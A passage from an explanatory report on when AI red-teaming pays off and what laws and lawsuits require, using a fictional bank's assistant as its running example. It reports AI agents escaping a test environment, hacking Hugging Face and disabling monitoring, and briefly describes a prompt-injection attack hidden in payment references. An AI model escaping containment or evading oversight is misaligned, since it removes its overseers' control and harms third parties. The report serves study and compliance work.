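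| 0.8% of the bank's value, the average in the cyber incident study | $80 million | 0.19 percentage points |
| 21% of the bank's value, the average in the study of five financial companies | $2.1 billion | 0.007 percentage points |

The figure from Durongkadej and colleagues would justify almost any red-teaming exercise, whereas almost none would be worthwhile if people forgot a chatbot scandal within a week. A vendor's business case that starts from the largest available loss estimate therefore deserves suspicion. The bank would do better to test its decision against a range of plausible losses, and to examine the estimate most closely if the decision changes within that range.

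The rule can also undervalue an exercise. One exercise may prevent several different failures, and the bank should add up the savings from all of them. A small company that could not survive a $5 million loss should be willing to pay more than the average saving, for the same reason people buy insurance.

### Harms the rule leaves untested

The rule counts only losses that fall on the company. Suppose an exercise would reduce the chance of the bank's assistant giving harmful debt advice by 1 percentage point. If the advice would cost customers $20 million, the exercise is worth an average of $200,000 to them, more than it costs. But if the advice would cost the bank only $1 million in compensation or lost business, the exercise is worth just $10,000 to the bank, and a manager who follows the rule will turn it down.

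The harms most likely to be missed are those whose victims do not know that the assistant was at fault, cannot prove it or have no practical way to complain. A customer who misses a payment after bad advice from the assistant may blame himself. Customers who write in Polish may get worse answers than those who write in English and not know it. Harm spread thinly over the public, such as that from false information about an election, may give nobody a reason to demand compensation. Companies almost never disclosed this last kind of harm in the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

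Fines and damages can add some of these harms to the financial case for red teaming by making the company pay for them. Until they do, that case will favour testing for harms that make headlines or lead to claims.

Very rare and severe failures are a different problem. Reducing the chance of a $5 million loss from 0.1% to 0.05% saves only $2,500 on average. If the failure is a death, the bank would also have to put a dollar value on that death before it could use the rule.

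The bank could use the calculation for failures that mainly cost it money, such as mistaken promises of refunds, and keep a separate list of harms it will test for regardless of the calculation. Dangerous advice from its debt adviser belongs on that list, because the bank loses no money when a customer receives such advice and tells nobody.

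## Laws and standards that require or reward red teaming

A law can make an organisation look for harms that would not cost it any money. The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them adversarially. Texas instead shields companies from liability for certain violations that their own testing uncovers. Most other official documents on red teaming, including those from the US standards agency NIST, are voluntary guidance.

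### The EU's duty to test the most capable models

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind the fictional bank's assistant, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. An AI system is a product, such as the assistant. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for a small group of models.

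Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", in order to identify and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

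The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria such as their capabilities and number of users.

A systemic risk is one that arises from a model's most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread damage, for example to public health or security. One example is a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The term does not cover a bank's assistant giving a customer a fraudster's telephone number, even though the customer could be severely harmed. A provider can therefore comply with Article 55 without testing anything that resembles the bank's product.

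According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* of the EU AI Act, a provider may use its own staff or independent outsiders to test a model, as appropriate, and should evaluate it especially before first putting it on the market. A recital explains the purpose of a law but creates no duties of its own. The Act's *Annex XI* lists red teaming as an example of the adversarial testing that a provider must describe in its technical documentation. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the provider does not have to publish it.

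A Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025 gives more detail. Its safety chapter lists several suitable methods, including red teaming, benchmarks and experiments on how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also commits signatories to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and, with some exceptions, to using independent evaluators.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show compliance another way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" because following one, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption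 that the provider has complied.

### Fines and first enforcement

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*), but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

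*Article 101*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for withholding documents or refusing access for an evaluation. When setting the amount, it must take into account commitments made under the Code of Practice.

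The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported on the next stage in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This questioning does not mean the Commission has found a violation, and it is too early to tell how it will judge the quality of anyone's red teaming.

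In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the Commission's AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Chinese business news site Yicai covered his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

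### Whether every high-risk system needs a red team

Vendors often apply the duty much more broadly. Synack, which sells security testing, writes in *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* that organisations must demonstrate that their systems withstand real-world attacks. Its claim concerns high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing. The relevant rules are in Articles 9 and 15 of the Act.

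*Article 9*, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must test the system before putting it on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. The article does not mention red teaming or adversarial testing.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. That would cover a prompt injection hidden in a payment reference. The article does not prescribe a method for checking this resistance.

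Together, the articles partly support Synack's claim that red teaming is mandatory for every high-risk system, but the claim goes too far. Testing must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include resistance to attack. A provider would probably have to try some prompt injections to show that a language model application resists them. But it could satisfy the articles with a fixed set of automated attacks and a pass mark, which is closer to a benchmark than to a red team.

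Thresholds set in advance also work better for known failures than for unexpected ones. The bank could repeat a known attack often enough to show that it succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts, but it couldn't set a threshold for a failure nobody had thought of. Finding those failures is the main reason to hire a red team.

The vendors' deadline may also be out of date. Articles 9 and 15 were due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The 2026 amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027. It set a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

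Most systems in use before those dates will be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption could leave older systems untested for years, and it gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the product safer.

### A ban that testing helps to satisfy

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, whether or not the systems count as high-risk. A provider can break the ban unintentionally if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

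Under the recitals to the amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the output, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. The ban does not require red teaming, but a provider of an image generator will struggle to show that its safeguards meet this standard unless someone has tried to defeat them.

Testers could break the law themselves by producing illegal images. According to another European Union recital, the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red teaming where national law provides a defence. The protection depends on the country, so a company needs legal advice before its testers start. The bank's assistant produces only text, so the bank can skip testing for illegal images.

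### Texas: protection for violations that testing finds

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, rewards red teaming but does not require private companies to do it. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation of the act's main chapter through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The same protection applies if it discovers the violation through feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes a violation has occurred, or by following guidelines set by state agencies.

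An internal review also qualifies, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Grammatically, this condition applies only to the internal review, so a company that finds a violation by red teaming does not also have to show that it follows such a framework.

Under a literal reading of the act, the company does not have to fix what it finds. But a court might be reluctant to protect a business that discovered a violation and did nothing, because the act also requires courts to interpret it broadly to protect people from known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Until a court decides, a company would be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

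A separate provision gives every company a chance to put things right. The state's attorney general, who alone can sue under the act, must send a written notice and wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue at all if, within that time, the company has:

- cured the violation;
- explained in writing, with documents, how it did so;
- changed its internal policies as needed to prevent a repeat.

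A company that does not cure the violation faces the following penalties.

| Type of violation | Civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, or a breach of the company's written statement to the attorney general | $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation |
| Continued | $2,000 to $40,000 for each day |

The act does not specify whether each chatbot conversation counts as a separate violation. If each one does, fifty conversations with uncurable violations could cost between $4 million and $10 million.

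The protection has limited value because the act prohibits so little. A company may not develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect on different groups is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. A company that intended the harm would rarely need a red team to discover it. If the bank's assistant accidentally gave dangerous advice to a customer in debt, the bank would probably not have violated the act, so it would not need the protection.

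Companies also do not need this protection for violations they find and fix before launch, because the attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The protection is therefore most useful to companies that keep testing after launch.

The Texas act removes one reason to avoid red teaming, the fear that a written finding will later count against the company. The state's attorney general can demand a system's known limitations and evaluation metrics during an investigation, so the state could well obtain a red-team report. The company could also use that report in its defence under the act, but not against claims brought under other laws.

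### Colorado's stricter defence, which never took effect

Under Colorado's 2024 AI law, a company that had committed a violation could avoid liability by proving that it had discovered the violation through red teaming, user feedback or internal review and then fixed it. To use this affirmative defence, the company also had to be following NIST's AI risk management framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

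These conditions would have rewarded companies for fixing problems as well as finding them. The law concerned discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as lending, and a company could have broken it without meaning to discriminate. A bank would therefore have had more to gain from Colorado's defence than from the one in Texas. But Colorado postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, so no court had to decide how thorough red teaming must be to earn the defence. Articles and sales material that still cite the 2024 defence are out of date.

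### California and New York: publishing what was done

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

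The law does not require developers to use a red team. A developer that promises red teaming in its framework and then skips it could face a penalty, so it can reduce that risk by promising less. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, places similar duties on large developers. Deployers such as the bank have no duties under either law. They can read the published summaries before choosing a model, but these will cover catastrophic risks, so they will seldom help the bank predict how a model will answer questions about overdrafts.

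### China's prescribed tests of outputs

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003 (2024), set out what to test in unusual detail. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over from it in November 2025. The 2024 text contained these requirements:

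| Part of the test | Minimum in the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Bank of questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions |
| Sample of answers that testers check | 1,000 questions, at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 in the bank; at least 95% refused in a sample of 300 |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 in the bank; no more than 5% refused in a sample of 300 |

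The listed risks include threats to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare for the compulsory assessment.

The separate limit on refusals, which few other rules have, is sensible because it stops a developer from passing by making a model refuse everything. But the questions are fixed in advance, so the test is a benchmark and not a red-team exercise. A service could also give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions and still pass.

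### Voluntary guidance

NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024 under an executive order that the US government has since revoked. The profile is still voluntary guidance, but Texas law names it as a framework that can support a company's defence. It suggests red teaming to check, among other things, whether a system resists prompt injection. It treats red teaming as one source of feedback, alongside field tests and consultation with the people a system affects, and advises further analysis of the results before an organisation bases decisions on them.

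OWASP's red teaming guide, published in January 2025, is more useful for testing the bank's assistant than Article 55, which covers only the model. The guide also covers the way the organisation has built the model into an application, the surrounding infrastructure and the behaviour of the finished product in use. OWASP cannot enforce the guide and does not certify that anyone has followed it.

The ISO/IEC technical specification on red teaming was still unfinished in August 2026. An existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify compliance. A certificate shows that the organisation has processes for handling risk, but not that a competent person has attacked any particular chatbot.

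### Which duties reach the bank

Suppose the bank offers its assistant through a subsidiary in Ireland and to customers in Texas. In everyday terms, the bank deploys another company's model, but under the EU AI Act it is probably also the *provider* of the assistant, because it built the system and offers it under its own name. Writing instructions for the underlying model or connecting it to help pages does not make the bank that model's provider. Fine-tuning the model, or training it further, does not automatically do so either, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest that fine-tuning has this effect when it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

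| Source | What must the model's provider do? | What must the bank do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test the model adversarially, if it has systemic risk | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Document the model and explain its capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Nothing specific to the bank's assistant | Make sure customers know that they are talking to an AI system |
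| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Agree in writing to give the bank the information and access it needs, if the system is high-risk | Nothing for this assistant; test it from December 2027 if it assesses credit |
| Texas act | Avoid the prohibited uses; no duty to test | Avoid the prohibited uses; no duty to test |
| California and New York laws | Publish safety frameworks and summaries, if it is a large developer | Nothing |
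| NIST, OWASP and ISO/IEC documents | Nothing, unless a contract requires it | Nothing, unless a contract requires it |

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text, entitles the bank, like any company that builds on a model, to enough information for "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider gives its detailed record of adversarial testing to the authorities instead, when they ask for it. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk do not have to supply either set of documents. A company that thinks a provider has not met its obligations can complain to the AI Office through a channel for downstream businesses, but this is a slow way to learn whether a model resists prompt injection.

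A contract would work better. In it, the bank could ask for a summary of the provider's red-team findings, notice before the model changes, and written permission to attack the assistant through the provider's interface. Without that permission, the provider may cut off the red team's access, as OpenAI did with one university laboratory.

The international law firm CMS writes in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* that a company that connects a model to its own documents becomes responsible for all the red teaming needed to catch malicious output, and should budget for it. This is good practical advice, since only the bank can test how the model behaves with its fee tables and payment references. But it overstates the law, because Article 55 does not transfer the model provider's duty to the bank.

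The bank's legal duties would change if it let the assistant assess loan applications. Credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses whose rules now start in December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The bank would then have to meet Articles 9 and 15 and make a written agreement with the model's supplier. If it had bought a finished assistant and given it this new purpose, the original provider would also have to disclose known failure modes and give the bank access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that buyers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so the bank should check the terms before it buys.

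Banking rules can require a red-team exercise, though for a different purpose. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, supervisors select important financial firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. Testers imitate real attacks on live systems that support critical functions. If supervisors selected the bank's Irish subsidiary, the test might include the assistant's connection to customer accounts, but it would be unlikely to examine how the assistant talks to a customer who cannot pay a debt.

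In Texas, a federally insured bank that obeys all federal and state banking laws counts as complying with the act's section on discrimination. The act's other prohibitions still apply to the bank.

### Whether mandates lead to better testing

Critics of mandatory red teaming expect companies to do the minimum and file the paperwork. There is some evidence for this in China, where some of the testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues never looked beyond a list of sensitive terms. A rule that prescribes the number of questions and the pass mark encourages minimal testing. But the interviews do not show what these companies would have done without the rules, and some might not have tested at all.

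Supporters of a mandate can point out that few developers of AI agents publish safety tests voluntarily, though some may test in private. The economic argument is stronger, because a mandate can cover harms that a company has little financial reason to look for.

How a rule defines success probably matters as much as whether it is compulsory. A provider can satisfy the wording of Article 55 by conducting and documenting even unimaginative adversarial tests, as long as the AI Office accepts them as state of the art. The Texas protection covers only violations that the company discovered, so a superficial test that misses a violation provides no protection. The Texas law therefore gives companies a better incentive to search hard, although it applies to very few harms and does not require them to search at all.

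The European Commission can expose superficial testing by evaluating a model itself and comparing its findings with the provider's. If its evaluators easily found a serious danger that the provider had missed, that would be strong evidence that the provider's red teaming was inadequate. This power deters superficial testing only if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to use it. National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, have been slow to prepare. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

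No published study appears to have measured whether a legal duty improves red teaming. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained with slightly more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations with those trained with slightly less, before and after August 2025. The most useful records are confidential, so the AI Office would have to do the comparison itself or give researchers access.

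The more immediate problem for the bank is that none of these laws requires it to test for bad advice about debt. A customer harmed by such advice would have to rely on older rules about negligence, misleading statements and the conduct of banks. Those rules can make the bank pay afterwards, but they do not require it to hire a red team.

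## Lawsuits and enforcement over chatbot and agent behaviour

Courts and regulators have begun to apply those older rules to chatbots. Few cases have reached a judgment, so most of the public record consists of allegations that no court has tested.

### Air Canada's wrong advice

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but it linked to a page with a rule against claiming the discount after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied for the discount, but got no refund.

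In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that reasonable reliance on that information caused a loss. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

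Moffatt received only C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. If the same mistake caused a thousand customers the same loss, they would be owed about C$650,000 in damages.

As Business Law Today notes, this was not a court decision, and other courts do not have to follow it. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it did not produce and providing no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, and the decision does not establish that the chatbot used a language model. The case is still a useful warning to a deployer that hopes to blame its software. An ordinary functional test comparing the chatbot's answers with the fare rules should have exposed the error.

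### The Character.AI suits and the bankruptcy

Character.AI let users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and responded dangerously when he talked about suicide. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and defective design.

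In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but did not decide whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Other families brought similar suits, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with families in several states for undisclosed sums, so no court has decided whether a Character.AI chatbot caused any of these deaths.

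Character.AI applied for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The lawsuits did not necessarily ruin the company, which investors had once valued at over $1 billion. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Its founders had also left for Google in 2024.

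The lawsuits could have contributed to Character.AI's trouble in ways that are hard to measure. Defending them cost money, and potential buyers or lenders may have worried about further claims. In November 2025, under pressure from families and regulators, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations, which must have driven away some users. It is impossible to work out how much of the trouble came from litigation, because the settlements are undisclosed. Even a list of the company's debts would not show this, because insurers or Google may have paid part of the settlements.

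The legal problems complicated the sale. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, state attorneys general told the court any sale had to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was a reservation of rights, not yet a formal objection. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), Jones urged the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had been entitled to collect the data behind its models. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the transfer would exclude under-18s' accounts and data.

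That bid would cover only about two-thirds of $50 million in debt, before bankruptcy costs. Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company may recover only part of it. A small developer or deployer can cause more harm than it can pay for, which weakens its financial incentive to look for the worst failures.

### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release the model ahead of a rival.

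OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's response that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Both sides rely on the same conversations, and OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, the company reported that the family wanted only some of them to stay sealed (OpenAI, 2025).

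Even if the chatbot referred him to help more than 100 times, a court would also have to consider what it wrote between those referrals. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A red team would miss that weakness if it sent one message about suicide, saw a helpline number in the reply and recorded a pass.

The Raine case is now part of a much larger group. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, the newest concerning a 15-year-old in Lebanon (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The sum at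 stake in the Raine case is unknown, partly because California bars plaintiffs from stating an amount in a complaint about a death or personal injury.

A central dispute before Judge Ethan Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a maker may have to pay for a defect even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families would have to prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI's testing would matter more to its defence.

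### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, which in California includes deceptive business practices.

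Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. The state also wants civil penalties, which California's unfair competition law caps at $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. Johnson (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

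OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said that since the incident it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and developed a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. Pointing to other laboratories could help OpenAI's defence if they took similar precautions, because its own may then look reasonable. But if the whole industry knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

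The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The distinction matters because staff would have known about the danger if they ignored the signs, but may only have had poor monitoring if they missed them.

This case is unusual because the alleged harm came from the testing itself. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public models, and a test of that kind needs strong containment. The fictional bank takes a simpler form of this precaution by giving its red team a copy of the assistant that contains only invented customers.

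### Orders from regulators and judges

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has penalised a company partly for failing to test a chatbot. DoNotPay advertised its service as a "robot lawyer", but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limitations, and stop making such claims without evidence. DoNotPay agreed to the order, so no court examined the allegations.

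This case supports red teaming only indirectly. The FTC objected to advertising claims that the company could not back up, and comparing the product with lawyers' work would have been closer to benchmarking than to red teaming. The fictional bank would run a similar risk if it advertised, without checking, that its assistant was as reliable as a debt adviser.

Some court orders impose no payment. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a California judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until 6 May, when the court would decide whether to issue a longer-term order. OpenAI had already suspended the account, but it also had to hand over the man's chat logs within days. A deployer that cannot quickly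 find one user's conversations would struggle to comply with such an order.

### How test records can help or hurt

A red-team report is a dated record of what a company knew. Its effect in court depends on the legal claim and on what the company did next. The table gives a simplified account of how US courts might use the report, though the rules vary between states.

| Claim | What must the claimant show? | How could the record help the company? | How could it hurt? |
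|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Testers looked for this harm, and developers repaired what they found | Managers knew about the failure and left it in place |
| Defective design | The design was unsafe, even if the company was careful | Retests showed that the proposed alternative was no safer | Retests showed that a safer version was available |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known about a risk and did not warn users | A competent search found no sign of the risk | The report described the risk before launch |
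| Deception | The company misled people | The results support its public statements | The results contradict them |

Evidence of care has helped OpenAI in court. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued the company for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. The judge found no proof of negligence, and cited OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors and its warnings to users. Her other reasons included that the journalist had not believed the claim and that Walters had suffered no loss, so OpenAI would probably have won even with less evidence of care.

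A plaintiff can use a company's red-team report against it, as New Mexico did in its case against Meta. At a trial that began in February 2026, the state presented results from Meta's internal testing of a chatbot product. The product had failed about two-thirds of the tests concerning child sexual exploitation and more than half of those concerning suicide and self-harm. Meta replied that the results had led it not to launch the product, and that the purpose of testing was to find such problems.

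If Meta's account is right, the exercise did what a red team is supposed to do. The figures do not measure how often the chatbots fail in ordinary use. A company can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by recording how its testers chose their attempts and what managers decided afterwards. In March 2026 the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over the safety of its social media platforms, but the verdict does not show how much the chatbot tests influenced the jurors.

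A company's published findings can also be used as evidence against it. According to Boone, California's attorney general cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring, as well as its later research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. OpenAI published both after the July attack, so they are weak evidence of what it knew beforehand. They are more relevant to the state's argument that the danger continues and that a judge should order changes.

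What a company knew matters in several other cases. A federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI and treated the failure-to-warn claim as depending on the risks the defendants knew about (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a separate case, Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If Florida's lawyers obtain such warnings, their dates and recipients will matter as much as their content.

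At the fictional bank, the red team rated the payment-reference attack as high severity and gave the head of the app team until launch to fix it. If the bank fixes it and the second tester's 300 attempts fail, the file is good evidence that the bank took care. If the bank launches without the fix and a fraudster uses the same attack, the customer's lawyer will have a written record of the fault, the likely victim and the manager responsible for fixing it.

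US judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The formula resembles the rule for deciding whether an exercise pays for itself, except that *L* includes other people's losses. In the earlier example of harmful debt advice, a $150,000 exercise was worth $10,000 to the bank but $200,000 to its customers. A bank that skips such an exercise to save money could therefore be negligent. The formula is only a guide, and courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. A customer who lost money might instead have to rely on a claim about misleading statements, as Moffatt did.

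### Why privilege offers limited protection

Companies sometimes have lawyers commission sensitive tests in the hope of keeping the results out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared because litigation is expected. Neither protects the underlying facts. The bank could perhaps withhold its lawyer's opinion on the payment-reference attack, but it could not withhold the fact that the attack worked just because it had told the lawyer about it in a letter.

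After attackers stole customer data from the US bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report from a security firm. A court ordered Capital One to hand the report over, largely because the firm already worked for the bank and would have produced a similar report without any lawsuit. Routine red teaming before a launch looks even more like ordinary business, so its findings are less likely to be protected from disclosure than those of a special investigation begun after a customer threatens to sue.

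A company that keeps its tests secret also usually can't use them as proof of reasonable care. If it discloses the favourable parts, a court might not let it withhold related ones. The company faces the same choice between secrecy and disclosure under the Texas defence for violations found by testing, because it has to show how it found the violation.

Deleting an awkward report is even riskier, because once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and a judge can punish it for destroying them. A sensible record separates what testers observed from what they guessed, and includes the fix or the reason for accepting the risk.

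### Whether the legal risk discourages testing

A company's lawyers may prefer not to know about failures that could be used against it, and there is some evidence that companies think this way. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold certain communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or alter findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings. The research concerned social media, but a red team's manager could easily receive similar advice.

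A calculation shows when the fear would be rational. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault will harm someone who then sues, and that the bank would pay $1 million if it had not known about the fault, but $3 million if it had known and failed to fix it. Without testing, the expected cost is $100,000. If testers have a 60% chance of finding the fault and developers then repair it 70% of the time, the expected cost is

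10% × [(0.4 × $1 million) + (0.6 × 0.3 × $3 million)] = $94,000.

If repairs work only half the time, the figure rises to $130,000. In this example, testing reduces the bank's legal costs only if developers repair more than two-thirds of what the testers find. The legal risk therefore mainly discourages testing by companies that do not expect to fix the faults they find. The calculation probably understates the benefit of testing, because a court may be more lenient towards a company that tried to repair a fault than towards one that did nothing.

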